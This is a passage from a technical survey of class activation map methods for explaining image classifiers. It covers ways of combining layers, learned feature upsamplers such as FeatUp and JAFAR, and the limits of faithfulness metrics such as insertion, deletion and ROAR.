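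*Relevance-CAM* (2021) disputes the premise that early layers lack class information, arguing that intermediate layers contain class-specific features but shattered gradients hide them. It therefore computes the weights by layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules that divides the score among the units of each layer in turn. Eshghi and colleagues note that the weights depend on which rules the user chooses.

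### A separate weight for each position

Grad-CAM does badly on early layers partly because it gives each feature map a single weight. If an edge filter responds equally to a cat's whisker and to a seam in the sofa, both get the same value in the map for "cat".

LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LayerCAM*, uses a separate weight for each position and drops negative derivatives:

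L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ max(0, ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

HiResCAM has the same formula without the inner maximum. The results differ when a cell contains evidence both for and against the class. If two maps have the values 2 and 3 at a cell, with derivatives of 1 and −1, HiResCAM computes 2 − 3 = −1 and leaves the cell blank. LayerCAM ignores the second map and gives the cell a value of 2, although on balance the cell lowered the score.

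In Dong and colleagues' tests, adding all five stages raised LayerCAM's IoU from 0.261 to 0.308, whereas it had lowered Grad-CAM's. When they changed Grad-CAM to average only the positive derivatives, the five stages together scored 0.269. Also discarding the smallest 20% of the positive derivatives in each map raised the score to 0.283. So the early layers contained useful information about the object, but negative and weak derivatives had hidden some of it. On pictures of defects in industrial surfaces, the modified Grad-CAM scored 0.354 and LayerCAM 0.289, so a separate weight for each position is not always better.

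However, IoU measures how well the map matches the object's outline. Discarding evidence against the class could improve that match while making the map explain the score less completely.

### Multiplying a coarse map by a fine one

Other methods use the coarse map as a mask for the fine one. In the row of eight positions below, a cat covers positions 2 to 5 and a fence post stands at position 7. The fine map responds to the edges of both. The coarse map has just two cells, and nearest-neighbor enlargement copies each to four positions:

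| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine map | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coarse map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product removes the fence post, as intended, and keeps the cat's left edge sharp. But it also removes the cat's right edge at position 5, because the coarse map is zero there, and multiplying by more maps can't restore it. Bilinear enlargement would reduce the loss, leaving 0.34 at position 5.

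No rule that combines the two maps position by position would solve this, because positions 5 and 7 have the same pair of values, 0.9 and 0, and so would get the same result. *Fusion-CAM*, which combines maps from different methods instead of different layers, roughly averages them where they differ. In this example, that would bring back both the cat's edge and the fence post, at about 0.45 each.

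Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced together with Grad-CAM, is the oldest of these products:

G(x, y, c) = U(L)(x, y) × B(x, y, c)

Here U(L) is the enlarged Grad-CAM map and B is the Guided Backpropagation map, with a value for each color c of each pixel. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the product for "cat" shows stripes only within the cat's patch. Guided Backpropagation partly copies the image and shows much the same detail for "dog", so the stripes are not evidence that the network used them to choose "cat".

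Gradual Extrapolation takes the detail from the feature maps instead. Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, starts with the coarse map and works back towards the image:

1. Enlarge the current map to the size of the preceding layer's feature maps.
2. Average that layer's C feature maps at each position, m(i, j) = (1/C) Σₖ Aₖ(i, j), and divide the result by its largest value.
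3. Multiply the enlarged map by m.
4. Repeat at each max-pooling layer until the map reaches the size of the image.

The extra steps add less than 10% to the computing time. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels the method ranked highest hurt VGG-16's predictions noticeably more than removing those ranked highest by plain Grad-CAM. Szandała cautions that the method cannot correct a coarse map that highlights entirely the wrong place.

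The averages in step 2 do not depend on the class, so they sharpen the maps for "dog" and "cat" in the same way. They can also shift the emphasis. For one photograph of a wolf, Grad-CAM highlighted the body, but after Gradual Extrapolation the highlight was around the head. The head may matter more to the network's prediction, or it may simply have more contrast and so produce stronger responses in early layers. Because the factors multiply across layers, a position with half the maximum average at each of four layers ends up with 1/16 of its original value.

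### RefineCAM

RefineCAM uses a class-specific map at every layer, which avoids Gradual Extrapolation's reliance on plain averages. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, apply any CAM-type method to a chosen layer l and to the deeper layers in a list, enlarge the maps to image size with bilinear interpolation, and multiply them:

R(x, y) = Π U(Lₘ)(x, y), over all listed layers m from l to the deepest

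Domeniconi and colleagues then rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. In a network with stages of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 cells, the method could involve multiplying four maps. They compare the product to a logical AND, since a pixel must have a high value in every map to stay bright. They acknowledge that the product cannot recover important regions that the original maps omit.

Part of the sharper appearance comes from the multiplication itself. Suppose all four maps were identical, with 0.9 at one pixel and 0.5 at another. The products would be about 0.66 and 0.06, so the brighter pixel would go from 1.8 times as strong as the other to more than ten times. The picture would look more focused even though the extra layers had added no information.

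The tests covered four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Besides methods already described, they included Score-CAM, which uses feature maps as masks and weights them by the resulting class scores, and ShapleyCAM, which derives its weights from game theory. The table gives ARCC, a composite of faithfulness, compactness and consistency where higher is better, before and after refinement:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
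|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement raised the score in 13 of the 20 comparisons and lowered it in the other seven. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it helped only Score-CAM. It lowered Guided Grad-CAM's score on all four networks, perhaps because that method already multiplies each map by a sparse pixel-level map, and multiplying several of the results together leaves too little.

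The "before" scores come from the shallowest layer tested, where CAM-type maps are noisy. The gains therefore show that deeper maps clean up a shallow one, but not whether the refined map is better than the usual map from the last layer. DeepLIFT, which needs no choice of layer, scored 0.54 on VGG11, higher than any refined map on that network.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested other ways to combine the maps on 100 photographs. Multiplication had a higher ARCC score than the geometric mean for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 with Grad-CAM++. The geometric mean of N maps is the Nth root of their product, so both rank the pixels in the same order. The difference must come from the parts of ARCC that depend on the pixel values, one of which rewards maps with a small total. This is a reason to prefer multiplication for a compact picture, but not evidence that it is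 better at finding important pixels.

### Winsor-CAM

Adding maps has the opposite weakness to multiplying them. A region missing from one map can survive, but so can noise. *Combi-CAM* (2026), for a network that estimates where a photograph was taken, simply adds the enlarged Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of the network. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, weight the layers instead:

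1. Compute a Grad-CAM map Lᵢ for every convolutional layer i.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the largest one.
3. Give each layer an importance score, which is the mean or maximum of its Grad-CAM weights, with negative results set to zero.
4. Choose a percentile p of the positive scores and lower every score above it to that value. Statisticians call this clipping Winsorization.
5. Rescale the positive scores to lie between 0.1 and 1, using the smallest and largest scores from before the clipping. Layers with a score of zero keep a weight of zero.
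6. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its layer's weight γᵢ, so that W(x, y) = Σᵢ γᵢ U(Lᵢ)(x, y).

For example, if four layers have importance scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, then at p = 100 step 4 changes nothing, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. At p = 50 the limit is 2.5, so the weights become 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25. At p = 0 all four weights are 0.1, which amounts to a plain average. Deep layers usually have the largest scores, so lowering p gives early layers more influence. Wall and colleagues intend users to adjust p to see either fine or broad features.

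They tested the method on six networks, using PASCAL VOC photographs that contain a single class. These are the results for correctly classified images with DenseNet121, the network on which it located objects best:

| Map | IoU (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
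| Winsor-CAM, same p for all images | 0.441–0.445 | 0.636–0.643 | 0.208–0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each image and score | 0.468 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

The last row is the main result, but it assumes a user who always finds the best of 11 settings, which may differ for each score. For IoU, finding it requires the object's true outline. With a fixed p, Winsor-CAM still beats Grad-CAM on all three scores. It also matches the objects better than the plain average, but is slightly worse on insertion and deletion at every setting. The weighting therefore improved localization on this network, but not faithfulness.

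Little of the improvement came from finer grids. Averaging only the layers in DenseNet121's last block, where every map is 7×7, raised the IoU from 0.390 to 0.425, and adding all the earlier layers raised it only to 0.428. In medical images, using only the last one or two blocks tended to locate polyps better than using all the layers.

### How interpolation changes the comparison

Wall and colleagues also repeated their tests with three ways of enlarging the maps. For ResNet-50, with mean importance scores and the best p for each image, the results were:

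| Interpolation | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, Winsor-CAM | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Winsor-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Winsor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| Bicubic | 0.353 | 0.381 | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.318 | 0.259 |
| Nearest-neighbor | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.352 | 0.256 |

Winsor-CAM leads on insertion with the two smooth interpolation methods, but Grad-CAM leads with nearest-neighbor interpolation, where its coarse blocks have the highest insertion score in the table. Winsor-CAM regains a narrow lead, 0.793 to 0.789, if it uses maximum instead of mean importance scores. A difference of this size between two methods may therefore reflect the choice of interpolation as much as the choice of layers.

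Wall and colleagues recommend using the same interpolation for all methods in a comparison. They consider nearest-neighbor arguably more faithful to the network's grid, and bilinear easier to read. Combining layers makes the picture less sensitive to this choice, because the 112×112 maps from early layers smooth over the edges of the 7×7 blocks.

### Why combining layers does not recover the lost detail

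A network's layers are steps in one calculation, so their maps are not independent evidence. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each response in any layer by its derivative and adding up the products gives the class score. Suppose the score is 4. The last layer might split it into 3 on the left and 1 on the right, while an earlier layer splits it into 2 and 2. Multiplying the two maps gives 6 and 2, which add up to 8, a quantity the network does not compute.

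Multiplication is also accurate only if a response in a deep layer came from the same place in the earlier layers. Receptive fields are much wider than a cell, so this may not be true. If part of the 3 on the left came from an edge on the right, multiplication still assigns it to the fine detail on the left. The picture is sharp, but its detail may not be what produced the deep response.

The result also depends on which layers the user includes. If a fine map is 1 at some pixel and a deep map is 0.5, their product is 0.5. Including two more deep layers with similar maps lowers the product to 0.125, so the combined map shrinks around the deep layers' peaks. Herdt and colleagues' tests are of little help in choosing layers, because the best hidden layer for insertion was not the best one for deletion.

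Another problem with Winsor-CAM is that its importance scores can change even when the network's output doesn't. If two layers have a ReLU between them, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the output the same. The first layer's responses become ten times as large and their derivatives a tenth as large, so its Grad-CAM map doesn't change. But its importance score depends only on the derivatives, so the score falls to a tenth, which can change the combined map. RefineCAM avoids this problem because it multiplies the layers' Grad-CAM maps together, and the rescaling doesn't change those maps.

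The weights between layers determine which early responses contributed to a deep one. Backpropagation follows those weights back, but in an ordinary network this reintroduces the speckle that was absent from the coarse maps.

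## Learned upsampling of feature maps

One can train a model to enlarge the deepest feature map instead of combining maps from several layers. F-CAM, an early example introduced by Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues in 2021, adds a second network, called a decoder, that turns the classifier's feature maps into a map the size of the image. There are no labels for which pixels a classifier uses, so F-CAM takes the brightest parts of an ordinary CAM as examples of the object and the darkest as examples of the background. A further training term favors giving nearby pixels of similar color the same label, which pulls the map's outlines towards edges in the photograph.

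Later methods enlarge the feature maps before a CAM is computed. For a vision transformer such as ViT-S/16, the upsampler starts with a 14×14 grid of feature vectors and produces one vector for each of the 224×224 pixels. The result usually looks far sharper than one from bilinear interpolation, which does not use the photograph. However, it is hard to tell whether the extra detail comes from the network or from the photograph.

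### FeatUp and its shifted views

Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *FeatUp*, borrow an idea from 3D reconstruction, where many flat photographs of a scene together determine its shape. Their method looks for one fine map that explains the network's coarse features for many slightly different versions of an image:

1. Pad, zoom or flip the image slightly, and run the network on each version to get its coarse features.
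2. Let the upsampler propose a fine feature map for the original image.
3. Apply the same padding, zoom or flip to the fine map, then shrink it to the coarse grid with a learned blur.
4. Compare the result with the network's real features for that version, and adjust the upsampler and the blur to reduce the difference.

A small example shows why shifting the image helps. Suppose each coarse cell contains the average of four consecutive fine values, so the first cell is (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/4. If the image moves one pixel to the left, the same cell becomes (h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅)/4. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves (h₅ − h₁)/4, which gives the difference between h₅ and h₁. That difference can't be calculated from the first view alone.

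For an image x, a network f and a set T of small changes t, the quantity to minimize is

L = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ ‖f(t(x)) − D(t(F))‖² / 2s² + log s ]

where F is the fine map and D is the learned blur. The number s is a predicted uncertainty that varies across the image. A large s reduces the penalty for a mismatch, but log s makes this costly, so the method ignores only features that it cannot reproduce. In one ViT example, these included tokens that changed position from view to view. Fu and colleagues suggest that such tokens might collect information about the whole image, which fits what Darcet and colleagues found about outlier tokens. Here the shifted views add real information about the network, because they expose features that do not belong to any fixed place.

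The faster of FeatUp's two variants learns a general upsampling rule from many images. The rule is based on an older technique, joint bilateral upsampling. Each new value is a weighted average of nearby coarse values, and a coarse value gets more weight the closer it is to the new value's position and the more similar the photograph looks at the two positions.

Take again the two neighboring cells with values 1 and 0, and suppose the photograph has an edge between 20 and 21 pixels from the first cell's center. Let the similarity weight be 0.9 for the cell on the same side of the edge and 0.1 for the other. At 20 pixels, the bilinear weights are 0.375 and 0.625, so the guided value is

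(0.375 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1) = 0.84

One pixel further on, the value drops to 0.06. With bilinear interpolation, it falls only from 0.375 to 0.344 between the same two pixels. The sharp drop comes entirely from the photograph, since both calculations use the same two coarse values.

The implicit variant is slower but produces crisper maps. It trains a small network from scratch for 2,000 steps on each image. This network takes a pixel's coordinates and color and returns a feature vector.

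### CAMs from FeatUp's features

Fu and colleagues tested both variants on CAMs for ViT-S/16, using 2,000 ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly. They kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels in each image, blurred the rest, and measured Average Drop. They also measured Average Increase, the percentage of images for which the network became more confident.

| Features used for the CAM | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
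|---|---|---|
| Original 14×14 grid | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| Larger input image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, general rule | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, implicit | 8.84 | 5.60 |

The implicit variant did best on both measures, but the gains were modest. The general rule lowered Average Drop by 0.41 points compared with bilinear interpolation. Enlarging the input image gave the worst scores, which suggests that in CAMERAS, averaging over several sizes matters as much as enlarging the image.

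### JAFAR and attention between image and features

Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, replace the bilateral rule with attention. A small image encoder gives each pixel a list of numbers called a query, which describes its color and texture. Each coarse cell gets a similar list called a key, which combines the average appearance of its area with the network's features there. The better a query q matches a key k, the more of that cell's feature vector the pixel receives:

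F(p) = Σ_c a(p, c) × F_coarse(c), with a(p, c) = softmax over cells c of (q_p · k_c / √d)

Here p is a pixel, c is a cell and d is the length of the lists. If a pixel's match scores with two cells are 2 and 0 after dividing by √d, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every new vector is a weighted average of vectors the network produced.

To train JAFAR, Couairon and colleagues shrink an image by a factor of two to four, run the network on both sizes, and have the upsampler predict the larger image's features from the smaller one's. The targets have at most 32×32 cells, the most the network provides for those images. After training, JAFAR enlarges feature maps to 448×448, which is finer than any target it trained on.

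Its CAM test used Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, again enlarged from 14×14 to 224×224 for 2,000 correctly classified images. This time the masked image kept every pixel with a positive value, so the visible area varied:

| Upsampling | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Area kept | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 18.5 | 59.9% | 61.7 |
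| SAPA | 8.5 | 32.7 | 69.6% | 55.4 |
| FeatUp, general rule | 15.3 | 24.0 | 58.2% | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 30.9 | 44.1% | 73.3 |

SAPA is an older upsampler that Couairon and colleagues trained for a specific task. ADCC combines Average Drop, the area kept, and how little the map changes when recomputed on the masked image. JAFAR's lead over FeatUp on ADCC comes entirely from its maps covering less of the image. If FeatUp's maps had covered 44.1% of the image with its other scores unchanged, its ADCC would have been 73.9. However, JAFAR raised the network's confidence more often than FeatUp while showing less of the image, which is better evidence that its maps select useful regions.

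### Upsamplers from late 2025 and 2026

JAFAR needs separate training for each network. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong et al., 2025) changes JAFAR's design so that one trained upsampler works with any network. *NAF* (Chambon, Couairon et al., 2025) goes further and computes the attention weights from the photograph alone.

Two methods from 2026 build on NAF's approach. Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026), in *PixelUp*, add guidance from a second pretrained network, which recognizes objects as well as colors and textures. Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorUp*, keep the interpolated map and add only a learned correction:

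F = F_interpolated + α (F_learned − F_interpolated)

With bilinear interpolation, the learned value of α was 0.62. At the pixel just inside the edge in the earlier example, this would give 0.375 + 0.62 × (0.84 − 0.375) = 0.66.

Researchers mainly test these methods on segmentation. They freeze the network and the upsampler, then train a single linear layer to label every pixel from the enlarged features. The table shows IoU in percent, averaged over classes, for DINOv3-B, a transformer trained without labels. Cityscapes contains street scenes with many thin objects, while the objects in PASCAL VOC are larger.

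| Method | Cityscapes, Singh and colleagues | VOC, Singh and colleagues | Cityscapes, Horikawa and colleagues | VOC, Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 63.0 | 86.9 | 64.06 | 86.97 |
| FeatUp | – | – | 63.53 | 86.60 |
| JAFAR | 62.1 | 87.0 | 63.25 | 87.08 |
| AnyUp | 60.3 | 86.6 | 61.52 | 86.56 |
| NAF | 65.0 | 87.8 | 66.29 | 87.81 |
| AnchorUp, bilinear | – | – | 66.45 | 87.71 |
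| PixelUp | 68.2 | 88.7 | – | – |

PixelUp has the largest lead over NAF, which it beat in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven networks and three datasets. AnchorUp roughly matches NAF with a quarter of the parameters. No test covered here compares PixelUp and AnchorUp directly, but their margins over NAF suggest that PixelUp is better at segmentation.

The older learned methods did no better than bilinear interpolation on Cityscapes. Chambon and colleagues found similar results across four datasets, where bicubic interpolation averaged 65.7, above JAFAR (65.5), FeatUp (65.0) and AnyUp (64.6) but below NAF (66.7). A sharper feature map is therefore not always more useful, even for segmentation.

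These scores are also weak evidence of how well a method explains a network's output. A segmentation layer should follow object edges, so a correct outline helps it whatever the outline's source. An attribution map, however, should show an outline only if the network's output depends on what lies inside it.

### Detail from the network or from the photograph

For the newer methods, most of the evidence suggests that the added detail comes from the photograph. NAF's weights do not depend on the network, yet it outperforms upsamplers whose weights do. When Wimmer and colleagues withheld the network's features from AnyUp's weighting step, its segmentation score on COCO fell only from 62.16 to 61.97. Horikawa and colleagues write that the missing detail "has to come from the image", and they found that AnchorUp's correction was nearly flat inside objects and strong along contours.

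PixelUp also uses guidance from a second network. Without it, PixelUp's average over three tests fell from 68.3 to 65.0. If someone used PixelUp to explain a classifier, a crisp outline might therefore reflect what the guiding network recognizes.

FeatUp draws on both sources. The shifted views contain new responses from the network, but Fu and colleagues report that giving the implicit variant detailed color information "dramatically improves resolution". They also show a rug's pattern appearing in the feature map although it is unrelated to the objects, a kind of failure they describe as rare. Singh and colleagues saw texture leak into the maps of earlier upsamplers, especially where an object and its background looked alike.

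A CAM makes the limits of these methods easier to see. At each pixel, it is a weighted sum of features, and JAFAR, AnyUp, NAF and PixelUp apply the same attention weights to every feature. The order of the two sums therefore makes no difference:

Σₖ wₖ Σ_c a(p, c) Fₖ(c) = Σ_c a(p, c) Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(c)

The left side is a CAM computed from enlarged features. The right side is the ordinary coarse CAM, enlarged with the same attention weights. The equality also holds for Grad-CAM before its ReLU, provided that its feature weights stay the same. These methods redistribute the 196 class values of a 14×14 map along lines in the photograph, but they cannot add new evidence about the class.

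### A cow recognized by the grass

Suppose a classifier recognizes cows only by the grass around them. In one photograph, a cow stands on a small patch of grass in a paved yard. A cell over the cow's body can still have a high value, because its receptive field includes the grass around the cow's feet. A neighboring cell over the paving has a value of zero.

Bilinear interpolation turns these two cells into a gradual slope across the cow's edge. With the weights from the earlier example, guided upsampling gives 0.84 just inside the edge and 0.06 just outside. The resulting picture shows a clearly outlined cow, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier had recognized its shape.

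A second classifier that did recognize the cow's body could produce the same coarse map. Given the same photograph and coarse map, NAF would produce the same fine map for both classifiers, so the outline cannot be used to distinguish them.

Guided upsampling is less misleading when the coarse map already highlights the right region. For example, if a cow stands in a meadow and the coarse cells are high over the grass and low over the cow, the upsampled map shows a bright meadow with a cow-shaped hole, which correctly points to the background. Each new value is an average of coarse ones, so the upsampler cannot make the cow bright if all the cells around it are dark. But if the coarse map is wrong, upsampling gives the error a convincing border.

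Average Drop could expose the error in the paved yard, because showing this classifier the cow without the grass would lower its confidence. The gains of FeatUp and JAFAR on this metric are therefore some evidence that object outlines often enclose what ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely on. But neither test controlled what the classifier had learned to use. A more direct test would be to train one classifier on the animal and another on its background, then check whether the fine maps differ in the right places.

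### Applying the classifier to new features

A CAM computed on upsampled features applies the classifier's weights to feature vectors that the original network never produced. With attention-based upsamplers, these vectors are at least averages of real ones, but the small network in FeatUp's implicit variant can return any vector.

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether a linear layer trained on original DINOv2 features still works on enlarged ones. The layer's segmentation score on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, was 39.73 with bilinear interpolation, 40.19 with FeatUp's general rule, 39.06 with JAFAR and 40.83 with AnyUp. It fell to 4.27 with LoftUp, another attention-based upsampler. LoftUp's training rewards the right similarities between pixels, but this does not keep the features in a form the original layer can use. A LoftUp map can therefore have good outlines but meaningless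 class values inside them.

Even when the features remain readable, the upsampled map may no longer average to the network's class score. Suppose two cells contribute 3 and 1, giving a class score of 2. Each cell covers four pixels, but the upsampler assigns six of the eight pixels to the first cell's object. The enlarged map then averages (6 × 3 + 2 × 1)/8 = 2.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the object's size in the photograph, so the map loses the exact decomposition of the score that made CAM attractive for networks with global average pooling.

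### How much consistency leaves open

Defenders of learned upsampling can reply that the fine map has to agree with the coarse features. FeatUp builds this requirement into its training, and AnyUp's training penalizes output that differs from the input when shrunk back to the original grid. An upsampler that added large responses that were absent from the input would fail such a check.

Requiring the upsampled map to agree with the coarse map constrains it, but only loosely. For each feature, the coarse 14×14 map has 196 values, while the fine map has 50,176. If each coarse value is the average of a 16×16 block in the fine map, agreement fixes that average and leaves 255 of the block's 256 values free to vary. In a block that contains both grass and cow, the upsampler could move the whole response from the grass to the cow without changing the average.

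Each further view in FeatUp adds at most 196 equations per feature, so determining every value would take at least 256 views, and more if some equations follow from others. Some patterns would remain undetected however many shifted views were added. In the example with averages over four values, adding +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the fine map changes none of the averages, wherever the window starts. Zooming reveals some of these patterns. At twofold zoom each cell covers two values, so a repeating +1, +1, −1, −1 no longer always cancels, but the alternating +1, −1 still does.

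Many fine feature maps can fit the same coarse one, and FeatUp chooses among them mostly by color, position and smoothness. Its implicit variant also checks the result against the network's responses to the image being upsampled. FeatUp's general rule and AnyUp use this check only during training, so neither guarantees agreement with the network's responses to a new photograph.

Consistency also depends on the assumption that a coarse feature comes from nearby fine features. In Fu and colleagues' listed settings for the implicit variant, the learned blur covers a window 29 positions wide. If a cell over the cow responds to grass 60 pixels away, FeatUp has to reproduce that response from fine features inside the window. It can match the coarse value perfectly and still place the evidence on the cow instead of the grass.

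## How fidelity is measured and what the scores leave out

A map that highlights the cow instead of the grass is wrong only if the classifier relies on the grass. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance what the classifier relies on, and the map is supposed to reveal it. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them may learn to detect the cross. An accurate map would then highlight the cross, and a doctor who compared it with the tumor's outline would call it wrong.

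### Boxes and exact outlines

Object outlines are still a useful rough check, since most image classifiers probably rely on the object to some extent. But the result depends heavily on how tight the outline is. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the share of photographs in which a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored about 0.61. For six of the methods, they also measured the share of the map's total attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map scored 0.18 on this measure.

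| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

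Where Grad-CAM scores perfectly against bounding boxes, only 51% to 60% of its maps' total attribution falls on the object. When the maps are scored against exact object outlines, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Coarse grids explain part of the loss of detail. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S all end with a 7×7 grid, and their Grad-CAM maps show square blocks 32 pixels wide. Swin's shifted windows aren't needed to produce these blocks, since PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S don't use them. If an object measures 20×20 pixels and a map fills the single 32×32 block around it, at most 400/1,024 = 39% of the map's total can fall on the object.

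The outline score has its own weakness, because it changes with the scale of the values. Suppose an object covers 18% of the image, and a map has the value 2 on the object and 1 everywhere else. The object's share of the map's total is 0.31. Squaring every value raises that share to 0.47, although the ranking of the pixels stays the same. VarGrad's values are variances, which are already on a squared scale, and this may explain some of its lead over SmoothGrad (0.58 to 0.46 on ResNet-50).

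Rankings on one network are a poor guide to rankings on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by box score on each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Near-ties explain some of the disagreement, since eight of the eleven methods the researchers could run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92. But near-ties don't explain Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55. EfficientViT uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every cell respond to the whole image. The researchers found that its last feature maps were much flatter than Swin's, and that Grad-CAM's peak often missed the object.

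### Removing and restoring pixels

Altering the image tests the network itself, so it needs no outline. However, the result depends on the shape of the altered area as well as on which pixels matter. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, scored maps for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with a constant fill for the missing pixels:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
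|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Gradient map | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods they tested and the worst insertion score.

Muzellec and colleagues' random scatter did nearly as well on deletion as a gradient map, which may be because scattered deletions affect more filter positions than a compact block does. If we delete every third pixel in every third row of a 224×224 image, about 11% of the total, nearly every position of a 3×3 filter covers a deleted pixel. Deleting a 75×75 square, which has about the same number of pixels, affects only 12% of the positions.

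Insertion, by contrast, favors smooth maps. If only the scattered pixels are visible, no position of a 3×3 filter has all nine of its pixels. The 75×75 square has 73×73 = 5,329 complete positions, so the network can start to recognize something.

The bias varies between networks. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) found that integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 in both insertion (0.554 to 0.498) and deletion (0.186 to 0.286).

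Insertion and deletion can also disagree for a good reason. Suppose a photograph shows two cats on a sofa. Either cat gives a "cat" score of 0.5, a second cat adds nothing, and the sofa adds 0.4 if at least one cat is visible. Two maps rank the three regions differently:

| Order | Score as regions appear | Average | Score as regions disappear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cat, sofa, right cat | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.575 |
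| Sofa, left cat, right cat | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.475 |

The first map scores better on insertion because one cat is enough for a fairly high score, but the second scores better on deletion because the other cat compensates for removing one, while nothing compensates for removing the sofa.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the network. A single score can't be right for both a map of what is sufficient for the prediction and a map of what is necessary for it.

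Some tests hardly distinguish the methods. Nishankar and colleagues also removed random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the changes in the class score with the attributions, much as μFidelity does. The average correlations all fell between −0.072 and 0.085, while those for single images varied by about 0.23, and a statistical test found no difference between methods. Each set contained only 0.4% of the image, so removing it may have changed the score too little. They used the software's default set size and only 20 sets per image, and other settings might work better.

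### ROAR and ROAD

If altering an image lowers its class score, the alteration may have removed important evidence, or it may just have made the image look unlike the training images.

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deals with this by training a new network on the altered images, as in Kim and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that several attribution methods did little better in ROAR than random rankings.

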